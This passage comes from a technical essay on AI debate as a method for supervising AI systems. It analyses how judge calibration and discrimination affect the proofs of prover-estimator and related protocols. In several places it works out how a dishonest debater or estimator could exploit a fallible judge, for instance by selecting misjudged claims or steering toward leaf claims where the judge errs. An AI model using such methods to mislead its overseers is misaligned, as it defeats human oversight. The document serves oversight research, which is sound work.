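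Recalibration also cannot separate claims to which the judge gave the same probability. Suppose a judge gives 80% to equal numbers of arithmetical and historical claims, of which 95% and 65% are true. The corrected probability is still 80% for both. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, discusses this as "grouping loss", the gap between the information one could observe and the information used in calibration. An evaluator who also recorded each claim's topic could do better, but the improvement would come from the topic, not the judge.

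### Correcting a judge as the outcomes arrive

Recalibration in hindsight removes all the calibration error. Foster and Hart show that a correction made in advance can do as well, even though the frequencies may drift. Their method, which they call calibeating, produces forecasts that beat the original Brier score by the original calibration error.

Their target is the judge's refinement score, which is uncertainty minus resolution. Their procedure replaces each answer with the share of true claims among the earlier claims that received the same answer. If a judge has said 90% nine times and seven of those claims were true, the tenth "90%" becomes 7/9, or about 78%. The first time an answer appears, any number will do. After t claims, the Brier score of the corrected answers exceeds the judge's refinement score by at most

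number of different answers × (ln t + 1) / t.

The limit holds for every sequence of claims and answers, even if an opponent chooses both. The excess arises because the procedure uses the average so far instead of the final average. For the i-th claim in a group, this adds 1/i of the squared error to the total, an amount no greater than 1/i. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows only logarithmically, so the excess per claim approaches zero as the number of claims grows.

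For a judge with two possible answers, the limit is 0.11 after 100 claims and 0.016 after 1,000. For a judge who answers in steps of 10%, it is still 0.087 after 1,000 claims. These worst-case limits are large compared with a typical calibration error of 0.01 to 0.06, so they provide little assurance for a small debate study.

The procedure uses only the grouping of the judge's answers, not their numerical values, so it also repairs a judge whose answers are reversed. Its output may be somewhat miscalibrated, but Foster and Hart give a second, randomised procedure that is calibrated as well. They also extend the method to several forecasters at once, for which one can group claims by the combination of answers. Two judges with eleven possible answers each have 121 combinations, so the limit becomes eleven times looser. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes that similar guarantees exist for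 the logarithmic score. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) says informally that the new forecasts gain calibration without sacrificing the original forecaster's expertise.

These results favour choosing judges by their resolution. The previous section described an underconfident judge and a calibrated judge with less resolution, both scoring 0.20. Recalibration would improve the first judge's score to 0.16 and leave the second's unchanged. In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart argue that nobody would blame a statistician for missing that the ratio of two obscure variables predicts the outcome. But if tripling the forecasts would have improved them, people would ask whether the statistician had looked at them at all.

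### When a debater chooses the claims

Calibeating requires somebody to reveal whether each claim is true after the judge has answered. Developers who use debate to supervise an AI system usually don't know the truth, which is why they are holding the debate. They can recalibrate the judge on test claims with known answers, but they have to apply the same correction to claims they cannot check.

A fixed correction can fail even when nobody is trying to defeat it. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose buyers had learned to order more than an old, uncalibrated forecasting model suggested. The company replaced the model with a calibrated and much more accurate one, and lost money until the buyers stopped ordering extra.

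In a debate, one side may look for claims on which the judge is wrong. Suppose the test set is the hundred claims from the previous section, and the judge says 80% for a group of 50 claims of which 40 are true, and 20% for a group of 50 of which 10 are true. Recalibration would change nothing, because the judge is already calibrated on this set. Now suppose a debater who knows the truth and can predict the judge's answers sends only the ten false claims that the judge rates at 80%. The judge gives the same answers as before, but all ten are badly wrong.

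The table gives this case and several others, with the debater choosing from the same 100 claims.

| Claims the debater sends | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| All 50 rated 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| The 10 false claims rated 80% | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 10 true and 10 false claims from each group | 0.09 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
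| The 10 false claims rated 80% and the 10 true claims rated 20% | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

Resolution also changes from its test-set value under this selection. It falls to zero in three of the four selected sets. In the last row it rises to the maximum, because the judge's answers separate true claims from false ones perfectly but in the wrong direction. Reversing the answers would fix this, but a person would have to learn the outcomes to know that, and anyone relying on the old record would be wrong about every claim.

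The second row shows that different kinds of selection damage calibration and resolution. A debater who can predict the judge's answers but doesn't know which claims are true can remove the resolution by sending only claims the judge will rate at 80%. The judge stays calibrated, because 80% of those claims are still true. To damage the calibration, the debater has to know something about the truth that the judge's answer doesn't reflect. A capable debater is likely to have such knowledge. The next section considers proofs that take an opponent's knowledge into account.

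Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that calibration is a property of a confidence measure together with a set of questions. A model that is calibrated on a whole benchmark is necessarily miscalibrated on the questions it gets wrong. They also tested a language model on 1,500 short factual questions, with the model stating its confidence in words. Earlier work had reported good calibration for this method, but they found a root-mean-square error of 0.778, equivalent to a calibration error of about 0.61. The models and questions differed from those in the earlier work, so the result does not isolate the cause, but it shows that a method reported to be well calibrated in one setting can be poorly calibrated in another.

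An evaluator can reduce the problem by letting trained debaters choose claims from a pool with known answers, then measuring the judge's calibration and resolution on those claims. The results would apply to debaters who select claims in a similar way, so the evaluator would have to measure again if further training changed how they select.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

In 2005, Gneiting and co-authors proposed a rival rule for forecasters, which is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, which for true-or-false claims means how close the answers are to 0% or 100%. It depends only on the answers, so a judge who answers 0% or 100% by coin toss is perfectly sharp. For a calibrated judge, though, each answer equals the frequency of true claims among those given that answer. The spread of the answers around the base rate therefore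 equals the resolution, and the rule selects the calibrated judge with the most resolution.

Calibration comes first because the user of a forecast may have no record of past forecasts with which to correct it. Foster and Hart give the example of a traveller who hears the chance of rain on landing in an unfamiliar city. If the forecast is calibrated, the traveller can unpack an umbrella whenever the figure is above, say, 70%, without studying how local forecasters use their numbers. *Verification*, a textbook chapter on evaluating forecasts, calls calibration the most fundamental aspect of forecasting skill because the best use of a forecast depends on it.

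Following the rule literally can mean rejecting a useful judge. The previous section's judge who said 90% and 10% was slightly miscalibrated and had a Brier score of 0.17. If the only alternative were a judge who always said 50%, the rule would require choosing that judge despite its worse score of 0.25. Recalibration removes the conflict by changing the first judge's answers to 80% and 20%. Bröcker proves that the recalibrated answers have the best expected score of any forecast that can be made from the original answers.

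Both Bröcker's result and the rule assume a stable relation between answers and outcomes. Bröcker notes that weather services issue forecasts for long periods under more or less stationary conditions, which lets them build archives for checking calibration. A debate developer can build such an archive only from claims with known answers. If debaters then select different claims, a judge that met the calibration requirement on the archive may no longer meet it, and the developer will not see the outcomes needed to detect the change.

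## Proofs in which the judge's answer is paid as a number: prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, probabilities determine each side's reward, and an AI system called the estimator states nearly all of them. The human gives only the last answer, and in the proofs the human is an oracle who is always right and always answers 0 or 1. The proofs therefore require a kind of calibration from the estimator. Finding out what they would require from a human means replacing the oracle with a person who can be wrong.

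Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the protocol to deal with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. Their example is a very large number, the product of two primes. Both debaters can quickly test that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can still argue that the number is prime by splitting the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range contains none. The opponent knows that at least one of these subclaims is false but not which. In earlier protocols, the opponent had to pick a false subclaim to win, and would usually pick a true one.

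### The rules

The estimator's opponent, the prover, breaks claims into subclaims. A debate runs as follows.

1. The prover answers the original question with "true" or "false", and the estimator states a probability p that the claim is true. The protocol then makes a random draw that comes out true with probability p. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover receives a small opening reward.
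2. The prover bets on whether p is wrong. The bet, a, is 1 if the prover thinks p is too low, −1 if it thinks p is too high, and 0 if it thinks p is about right. The prover also breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, and the protocol draws "true" or "false" accordingly. Each probability can depend on the earlier draws. A fixed rule, such as a majority vote, turns the drawn answers into an answer m for the claim, either 0 or 1. The prover receives a(m − p) times the stake for that round.
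4. The prover picks one subclaim to debate next. The estimator's probability for it becomes the new p, and the debate returns to step 2 with a larger stake.
5. After d breakdowns, the debate reaches a leaf claim. The prover bets once more, the oracle gives its answer O, and the prover receives a(O − p).

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Step 3 tests whether the estimator is consistent. If the estimator gives a claim 20% and then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply 100%, the prover gains by having bet that 20% was too low. In step 5, the prover must supply the evidence for the leaf claim without seeing the rest of the debate, so it cannot adapt the evidence to the dispute.

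### Stability

The stakes grow by a fixed factor, ρ, which measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. An argument is stable if ρ is small. If an estimator is wrong about a claim by some amount, it must be wrong about one of the subclaims by at least 1/ρ of that amount.

For example, suppose a claim is true if most of five studies support it, and four of them do. The estimator wrongly gives the claim only a 20% chance and gives the studies probabilities consistent with that. In 80% of the draws, at least two of the four supporting studies must come out as not supporting. That is an average of at least 1.6 errors per draw across four studies, so the estimator must understate the probability of at least one study by 0.4 or more. An error of 0.8 on the claim therefore leads to an error at least half as large on some study, so ρ is 2.

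*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows that this measure of stability, ρ, is the same as fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of computation. When two thirds of a large set of papers support a claim that needs a majority, ρ is about 4. When 50 of 99 papers support it, a mistake about one of those 50 overturns the result, and ρ is 50. If the claim requires every one of n subclaims to be true, as in a mathematical proof, ρ is n. An estimator can therefore be wrong by only one percentage point about each step of a 100-step proof and still be completely wrong about the proof as a whole.

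The 2025 version of the paper also contained an error in its definition of stability. It used the probability of each subclaim given the earlier draws, while the corrected version of July 2026 uses each subclaim's overall probability. The difference matters when errors occur together. Suppose the five studies all support the claim, but the estimator gives a 10% chance that all five fail at once. In nine draws out of ten, the prover sees a probability of 90% for the first study and 100% for each of the others, so the largest visible error is 0.1. The probability for the claim is also off by 0.1, but the 2025 proof assumed that a stable breakdown would make this error smaller than the largest error about a subclaim, typically half as large. Three researchers who joined the project as co-authors found and fixed the mistake.

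### What an honest prover can earn

Theorem 6.1, the main result of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, guarantees completeness and soundness. The completeness guarantee is that if the prover is honest, can answer every subclaim it raises, and uses stable breakdowns, its expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), regardless of the estimator's strategy or computing power.

With the five studies and one breakdown, the opening reward is 1/4, the stake on the consistency check is 1/2 and the stake on the leaf claim is 1. If the estimator correctly gives the claim 100%, the prover receives the opening reward of 0.25 and nothing more. If the estimator gives it 20%, the expected opening reward falls to 0.05, but the prover bets that 20% is too low. The estimator can then do one of two things:

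- It can stand by its 20%. The consistency check then pays nothing, but the estimator must understate at least one supporting study by 0.4. The prover picks that study, the oracle confirms it, and the prover gains 0.4.
- It can give accurate probabilities for the studies. They imply that the claim is certainly true, so the consistency check pays 1/2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

The prover earns 0.45 either way, so the estimator does best by estimating correctly from the start. The two amounts are equal because the stake doubles while the error can shrink by no more than half. The same reasoning applies to every further breakdown, so the guarantee holds for debates of any depth.

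The guaranteed payoff shrinks quickly with depth, but the argument grows much faster. With ρ = 4 and five breakdowns, the payoff is 1/4,096. If each breakdown has 99 subclaims, the full argument has about 9.5 billion leaf claims. A protocol that picked subclaims at random would rarely find a single flaw in an argument that large.

### What a dishonest prover can earn

Soundness limits the payoff of a prover that gives wrong answers. For every prover strategy, some estimator holds the average payoff to at most

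share of questions answered correctly × 1/ρ^(d+1) + η.

The margin η can be arbitrarily small, but a smaller margin requires more computation from the estimator. In the example with five studies, a prover who is right on 60% of questions can earn at most 0.15 + η, while an honest prover earns at least 0.25. Soundness does not require stable arguments. A prover may lose with a correct but unstable argument, in which case the protocol's error is to reject the claim.

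The proof rests on a comparison between true answers and random draws. Let y be the truth of a subclaim, 0 or 1, and let ŷ be a random answer that comes out as 1 with probability p. For any bet a that the prover makes before seeing the answer,

average of a·y − average of a·ŷ = average of a(y − p).

The left side measures how well the bet distinguishes true answers from the estimator's draws, and the right side is the prover's profit from betting on the truth. A prover who cannot tell them apart therefore cannot profit by betting against the estimator's probabilities.

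A consistency check applies the rule to drawn answers rather than true ones. If the prover cannot tell drawn answers from true ones, replacing the draws with the truth changes its average reward by at most a small amount δ. The rule then gives the true answer to the current claim. The prover's remaining gain is also at most δ, because the estimator's probability for that claim passed the same test in the previous round. Each round therefore adds at most 2δ to the prover's reward.

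Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, introduced the underlying idea. They imagine a medical board checking a program that predicts five-year survival. The board sees patients' files with either the real outcomes or outcomes drawn from the program's probabilities. The program passes if the board cannot tell which kind it has received. Dwork and her co-authors define four versions of the test:

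- The board sees only the files and outcomes. To pass, the program's average prediction must be right for every group of patients that the board can pick out.
- The board also sees the predicted probability for each patient. The program must then be calibrated within each of those groups, a property called multi-calibration.
- The board can also ask for predictions about other patients.
- The board can read the program's code.

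The prover in a debate sees the estimator's probability before betting, so the second version is the closest. The estimator has to be calibrated on every group of claims that the prover can recognise. If it were calibrated only over all claims together, a prover could bet one way on legal claims and the other way on medical ones.

A predictor can pass these tests without being close to the truth. Dwork and colleagues describe a population in which half the outcomes are certain to happen and half are certain not to, but no efficient observer can tell which are which, so the best feasible prediction is 50% for everybody. They also prove that, for the first two versions, the size of the predictor depends on the complexity of the tests and the accuracy required, but not on how complicated the truth is. This allows an estimator to defend itself against claims too hard for it to settle.

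Brown-Cohen and colleagues build such an estimator by starting with equal probabilities for every combination of answers. Whenever the prover has a way to tell the draws from the truth, they adjust the probabilities to remove it. They show that this process must end after a limited number of adjustments. That number grows with 2^q, the number of possible combinations of answers to q subclaims. Five subclaims have 32 combinations, but 99 have about 6 × 10²⁹, so the construction is practical only for breakdowns into few subclaims.

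Nobody can run the procedure on real debates, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The procedure is used to prove that a suitable estimator of limited size exists, but developers would have to find one through training. In the comments on a post about the protocol, Jacob Pfau of UK AISI asked whether proving existence might be too weak a result to matter in practice.

### Calibration without resolution can be enough

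The factoring example shows how an estimator can defend itself without knowing where the flaw is. Suppose the prover splits the possible factors into 100 ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives every range a 99% chance of being free of factors. It is then a constant judge of these 100 subclaims, and its calibration error and resolution are both 0.

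If the prover picks a range and bets that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining one. Its average gain is zero, as it would be if it bet that 99% is too high. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that if the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the estimator's typical error drops from 1/q to 1/q².

The estimator's probabilities for the ranges must also be consistent with its 0% estimate for the original claim, which is false. If it gave each range an independent 99% chance of being free of factors, all hundred would come out free of factors in 37% of draws, and the consistency check would reward a prover who had bet that 0% was too low. The estimator can avoid this by making each probability depend on the earlier draws. It gives the first range 99/100, the second 98/99 if the first came out free of factors, and so on down to 0 for the last range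 if all the others did. Once a range comes out containing a factor, the rest get 100%. Every draw then contains exactly one false subclaim, and each range still has an overall probability of 99%.

This defence fails if the prover knows the factor. The prover can then pick the range that contains the factor, bet that 99% is too high, and gain 0.99. The proof rules this out by letting the estimator use the same functions as the prover, so the estimator can use any method the prover has for finding the flaw. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the post introducing the protocol, asked what happens if only the prover knows where the flaw is. Irving replied that the guarantee requires the estimator to know what the prover knows. He thought this was achievable if the two are similar models and the estimator can see the prover's reasoning or context, but not if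 the prover is a very different or stronger model.

The estimator therefore needs enough resolution to keep the prover from using its knowledge to exploit the estimates. The amount needed can be none, as with the unknown factor, or nearly the maximum.

### What follows for training

Theorem 6.2 uses the two guarantees to derive a prediction about training. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the prover commits to a strategy first, the estimator responds to it, and neither can do much better. By the theorem, the prover answers all but a small share of questions correctly in every such equilibrium.

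The reasoning is short. Let T stand for the honest payoff, 1/ρ^(d+1), and suppose each side is within α of its best result. If the prover is wrong on a share w of questions, it earns at most (1 − w)T + η + α. It could have earned T by being honest, so at equilibrium it must earn at least T − α. Therefore

w ≤ (η + 2α)/T.

With T = 0.25 and both margins at 0.005, the prover is wrong on at most 6% of questions. With T = 1/4,096, the margins would have to be about a thousand times smaller to give the same limit. The limit excludes questions on which no stable argument exists or the prover does not know the answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume such questions are rare.

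Li and colleagues, who include four of the corrected paper's six authors, point out that soundness holds only on average over questions, so an estimator can lose to a dishonest prover on a particular question. The right estimator may also depend on the prover's strategy in a complicated way, so developers would have to keep retraining the estimator as the prover changes. Their protocol avoids both problems and does not use an estimator's probabilities.

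Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, was impressed by the technical work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. In her comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving, she explains that the original challenge was to tell good arguments from obfuscated ones, and that one can always be safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The protocol's usefulness then depends on how many true claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that such arguments exist when a claim has enough independent evidence, but they leave open how often claims have such evidence in practice.

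### Replacing the oracle with a person

The following calculations extend the proofs to a judge who states a probability, and do not come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Let h be the judge's probability for the leaf claim and y the truth. The last reward is then a(h − p) instead of a(O − p), and it splits into two parts:

a(h − p) = a(y − p) + a(h − y).

The first part is the prover's profit against an estimator when the oracle is right, which the soundness proof already limits. The second is the extra profit from the judge's error. Soundness still holds if, for every bet the prover can compute, the average of a(h − y) is small compared with the honest payoff T. Otherwise, a dishonest prover could earn as much as an honest one.

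How demanding this is depends on what the prover knows. If the prover's bets depend only on h, it does best by betting against the judge's miscalibration. Its average profit is then the average gap between the judge's answers and the observed frequencies, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated judge. If the prover knows the truth, it can profit from every error, and its average profit is the judge's average absolute error.

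The next table applies this to the hundred claims used earlier, which fall into two groups of 50, one 80% true and the other 20% true. It shows the most a prover can gain per claim from the judge's errors. In the middle column, the prover can recognise the two groups but knows nothing more about which claims are true.

| Judge's answers to the two groups | Prover knows only h | Prover recognises the groups | Prover knows the truth |
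|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The judge who always says 50% is safe only from a prover who knows nothing beyond the judge's answers. If the prover can tell the two groups apart, the judge needs enough resolution to do the same. A prover who knows the truth can gain 0.32 per claim even against the calibrated judge who says 0.8 and 0.2, which is more than the honest payoff of 0.25 in the example with five studies.

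For a calibrated judge, the figure in the last column depends only on resolution. When such a judge says h, the claim is true with frequency h, so the average absolute error is h(1 − h) + (1 − h)h. Averaged over all the answers, this comes to

2 × (uncertainty − resolution).

The constant judge has a loss of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the judge who says 0.8 and 0.2 has a loss of 2 × 0.16 = 0.32. A calibrated judge with two equally common answers would have to say about 0.97 and 0.03 to bring the loss down to 0.05, which is a resolution of about 0.225 out of a possible 0.25.

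The overconfident judge, who answers 1 and 0, does best in the last column. This is the flaw in absolute error described in the first section, so rewarding judges by this measure would be a mistake, although it correctly describes how much a fully informed prover could take from them.

All these averages are over the leaf claims the prover actually sends. A prover that bets only on the ten false claims that the previous section's judge rates at 80% gains an average of 0.08 per claim over all hundred claims. If it can steer every debate to one of those ten, it gains 0.8 per claim.

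Statisticians have long studied calibration on selected cases, though for other reasons. Belot (2013) notes that each set of rules for selecting days defines its own notion of calibration for a weather forecaster. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that two sequences of forecasts that both meet a strict enough calibration criterion must agree in the long run. The probabilities they agree on still depend on how much information the forecasts use. In a debate, the prover's information sets the standard, and the judge usually has less information than the prover.

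### Could the estimator predict the judge instead?

An estimator trained against a fallible judge would have a reason to predict the judge's answer instead of the truth. If p always equals h, the last reward is zero however wrong the judge is. Charlie Steiner raised this possibility in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving, but suspected that predicting the judge would not protect the estimator, because human answers may be inconsistent with one another.

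Suppose a true claim can be broken down in two ways, each into subclaims that must all be true for the claim to be true. The judge gives 100% to each subclaim in the first breakdown but only 80% to each in the second. If the estimator opens with 100% for the claim, the prover chooses the second breakdown and bets that 100% is too high. An estimator that copies the judge's 80% for each subclaim can't make all of them come out true more than 80% of the time, so with a stake of 1/2 the prover gains at least 0.1. If the estimator opens with 80%, the prover chooses the first breakdown, bets the other way and also gains 0.1. Opening with 90% only halves the loss.

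Irving answered Steiner by separating two questions about debate, which is a quick way to evaluate a tree of human judgments too large to work through in full. The first is whether the full tree would give a safe answer, and the second is whether training on debates leads to that answer. Systematic human bias can make the full tree's answer unsafe, whatever the protocol does. Irving added that some protocols might withstand particular kinds of systematic error, and called this a big issue that needed more work.

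### How much error an honest prover can survive

A judge's mistakes can also cost an honest prover its reward. In the completeness proof, the prover always bets towards the truth. If the judge is off by e on the leaf claim, the prover receives e less than it would from an oracle, so its guaranteed payoff falls from 1/ρ^(d+1) to

1/ρ^(d+1) − e.

In the five-study example, with ρ = 2 and one breakdown, suppose the judge gives a true leaf claim 0.8. If the estimator gives 100% to the claim and to every supporting study, the honest prover receives an opening reward of 0.25. It then bets that the 100% for one of those studies is too low, as the strategy requires, and receives 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, for a total of 0.05. With two breakdowns, the opening reward would be 0.125, and the prover would lose 0.075 overall.

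A prover that knows how far off the judge may be can do better by deciding at the start whether to bet. If the estimator's opening probability is within ρ^d × e of the truth, the prover takes the opening reward and abstains from then on. Otherwise it bets in every round, because its later winnings outweigh the judge's mistake. Its guarantee becomes (1 − ρ^d × e)/ρ^(d+1), or zero if that is negative.

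| Breakdowns (ρ = 2) | With an oracle | Judge says 0.8, prover always bets | Judge says 0.8, prover decides at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.125 | −0.075 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | −0.1375 | 0 |

The tolerable error is thus below 1/ρ^(d+1) for a prover who always bets and below 1/ρ^d for one who chooses whether to bet. The 2025 version of the proof would have suggested a much looser limit. In that version, ε was the smallest error worth betting on. If the estimator's error lasted until the leaf claim, the honest prover won at least ε there, after losing at most ε/4 earlier. That left room for a judge error of about 3ε/4 at any depth. The corrected guarantee has no such fixed margin, so deeper debates need more accurate judges.

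Whether recalibration would help depends on how many of the leaf claims given 0.8 are true. If all of them are, an experimenter with a record of the judge's answers can replace 0.8 with 1 and restore the full guarantee. If a fifth of them are false, the judge is already calibrated and only better resolution would help. The average error may also understate the danger, because the honest prover pursues whichever subclaim the estimator has misjudged most. A dishonest estimator can therefore steer the debate by putting its largest errors on the subclaims where it predicts the judge will be least accurate.

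## Proofs in which the judge gives a verdict: discrimination at the last claim

In prover-estimator debate, the judge's answer enters the reward as a number. In other protocols, the judge says only whether the last claim is true or false, and this verdict decides who wins, however confident the judge is. The result depends on the judge's discrimination, which here means rejecting false claims more often than true ones. In the protocols below, one debater, Alice, defends an answer and the other, Bob, challenges it.

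### The 2018 theorem

For their theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast computer program that reads a statement and returns "true" or "false". They proved that for any problem in the class PSPACE, there is such a program that makes the right answer win under perfect play. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

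One example is counting the prime numbers below some very large number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on until a single number remains. The judge only has to add, subtract, and test whether that last number is prime.

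The program makes no mistakes and states no probabilities, so the theorem does not require calibration or tolerance of error. Irving and colleagues inferred that there must be some threshold of judging ability above which only the debaters' abilities limit debate. They did not say where this threshold is, and left open whether people are above it.

### When people's own answers define the truth

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) allows the judge's answers to vary. Each question has a fixed probability of a "yes", as if the protocol put it to a random rater from a large pool.

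In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and writes a procedure for reviewing the published studies. One step excludes studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice carries out the procedure and states, for each study, the probability that a person would see such a flaw. If she says 3/4 for one study and Bob disputes it, the protocol sends that question to human raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins.

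Alice's probability therefore has to match the frequency of the raters' answers. If three quarters of raters see a flaw in a sound study, 3/4 is still the correct probability. The raters cannot be miscalibrated, because the proof has no standard of truth other than their answers.

If Bob doesn't dispute a step, the debaters turn Alice's probability into a "yes" or "no" using a random number they both help generate, so neither can control the outcome. The theorem guarantees that an honest debater on either side wins at least 60% of the time. Taking the majority result of about 65 debates raises that to 95%.

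The number of human answers needed to settle a dispute grows with K², where K measures how far small changes in the raters' answers can move the final result. If a conclusion needs 100 separate "yes" answers, K is about 100, and lowering the probability of each answer from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 37%. The constants in the published protocol are far too large to be practical. Even with K = 1, the judge would need about 20 million answers to one disputed question.

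The theorem guarantees only that the debate reaches the same answer as the full procedure would with the same raters. Whether that answer is right depends on discrimination. If 60% of raters see a flaw in flawed studies and 40% see one in sound studies, the procedure can ask many raters and follow the majority. If 50% see a flaw in each kind of study, no procedure can tell flawed studies from sound ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is wrong about some questions.

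### Finding a lie by random choice

The protocol of Li and colleagues works as follows.

1. Alice answers the original question with "true" or "false".
2. She breaks the claim into subclaims and answers each of them. A fixed rule, such as a majority vote, must turn these answers into her answer to the claim.
3. Bob works out how sensitive the result is to mistakes about the subclaims. If the sensitivity is above a limit, ρ, Alice loses at once.
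4. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim at random, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim.
5. After d breakdowns, the judge rules on the leaf claim. Alice wins if the verdict agrees with her answer.

The measure in step 3 is fractional block sensitivity, which the previous section used to measure stability. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims for which reversing all of Alice's answers would change the result. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this. Bob then draws a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight.

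Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim that needs a majority. Reversing 17 of the 66 leaves 49, which is less than half, so any 17 of them form a sensitive block. Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and the others zero, for a total of about 3.9, close to the earlier figure of about 4 for a two-thirds majority. If the claim is false, Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so a random draw from the 66 finds a wrong answer with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%.

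The same reasoning works for any rule. If Alice's answer to the claim is wrong, the subclaims she answered wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would change the result. That block has weight at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob draws a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, even if he doesn't know which answers are wrong. After d breakdowns, the judge faces a wrong answer with probability at least ρ^(−d).

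With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that probability is 1/64. An honest Alice with a suitable breakdown never loses if the judge is always right, so a single loss proves that she lied. A lying Alice has less than a 5% chance of surviving about 190 runs. If each breakdown has 99 subclaims, the full argument has 970,299 leaf claims.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can use the judge only by asking it questions can do much better. If every breakdown has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the leaf questions are different, being right 95% of the time requires at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions, which is 58 in this example.

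### A judge who makes mistakes

In this model, a leaf claim is true whenever the judge says it is, so the judge cannot be wrong. The calculations below, which are not from Li and colleagues, extend the result to a fallible judge.

Treat Alice's answer at the end of the debate as the leaf claim. Suppose the judge rejects false leaf claims at a rate β and true ones at a rate α. An honest Alice then loses a share α of her runs. If a lying Alice ends up defending a false leaf claim in a share s of her runs, she loses

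sβ + (1 − s)α = α + s(β − α).

Since s is at least ρ^(−d), the gap between a liar's losses and an honest debater's is at least

ρ^(−d) × (β − α),

provided that β is larger than α.

This formula doesn't include the judge's stated probabilities. The earlier judge sorts a hundred claims into groups that are 80% and 20% true. If it accepts every claim it rates above 50%, β is 0.8 and α is 0.2, whether it says 0.8 and 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.6 and 0.4. A constant judge treats true and false claims alike, so β − α is zero and no number of runs will expose a liar. For the judge with reversed answers, β − α is −0.6, and lying Alices lose less often than honest ones.

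The resolution of a set of verdicts is related to this difference. If b is the base rate and r is the share of claims the judge rejects, then

resolution of the verdicts = [b(1 − b)(β − α)]² / [r(1 − r)].

For the sorting judges this gives 0.15² / 0.25 = 0.09, as before. Resolution is zero exactly when β equals α, but because the difference is squared, resolution does not show which of the two is larger.

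Calibration can still matter indirectly if the protocol uses a fixed cutoff. Suppose a judge assigns 90% to the mostly true group and 60% to the mostly false one. With a 50% cutoff, the judge accepts everything, and β and α are both zero. Raising the cutoff to 75% restores the difference of 0.6.

The next table shows how many runs it takes to tell an honest Alice from a lying one, with a 5% chance of error each way. The assumptions are that ρ = 4, d = 3, and the liar presents the judge with a false leaf claim in only 1 run out of 64.

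| β | α | Honest Alice loses | Lying Alice loses | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 1.56% | 190 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0.78% | 380 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% | 2.53% | 760 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% | 11.25% | 6,600 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 20% | 20.94% | 20,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 50.78% | 44,000 |

With β = 0.9 and α = 0.1, Alice loses about 660 of 6,600 runs if she is honest and about 742 if she is lying. Each total has a standard deviation of about 25, so an evaluator who concludes that she is lying when she loses more than 700 runs will be right about 95% of the time in either case. With fewer runs, the two ranges would overlap too much for this accuracy.

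False alarms increase the number of runs required much more than missed lies do. Two rows of the table have β − α = 0.5, but one requires 380 runs and the other 44,000. If the judge never rejects a true claim, a single loss proves that Alice lied, even if the judge misses half the false claims. But if the judge sometimes rejects true claims, Alice also loses when she is honest, and the few extra losses from lying are hard to detect among the many that would occur anyway.

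It can therefore be better to reject a leaf claim only when the judge is nearly certain that it is false. An earlier section described a calibrated judge who answers 100%, 60%, 40% and 0%, each for 25 claims. If every answer below 50% counts as a rejection, β is 0.8, α is 0.2, and the evaluator needs 20,000 runs. If only the answer 0% counts, β drops to 0.5, α drops to zero, and 380 runs are enough, even though the resolution of the verdicts falls slightly, from 0.09 to 0.083. For this protocol, a judge's ability to identify some claims that are certainly false matters more than its overall resolution.

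### Claims that a debater would choose

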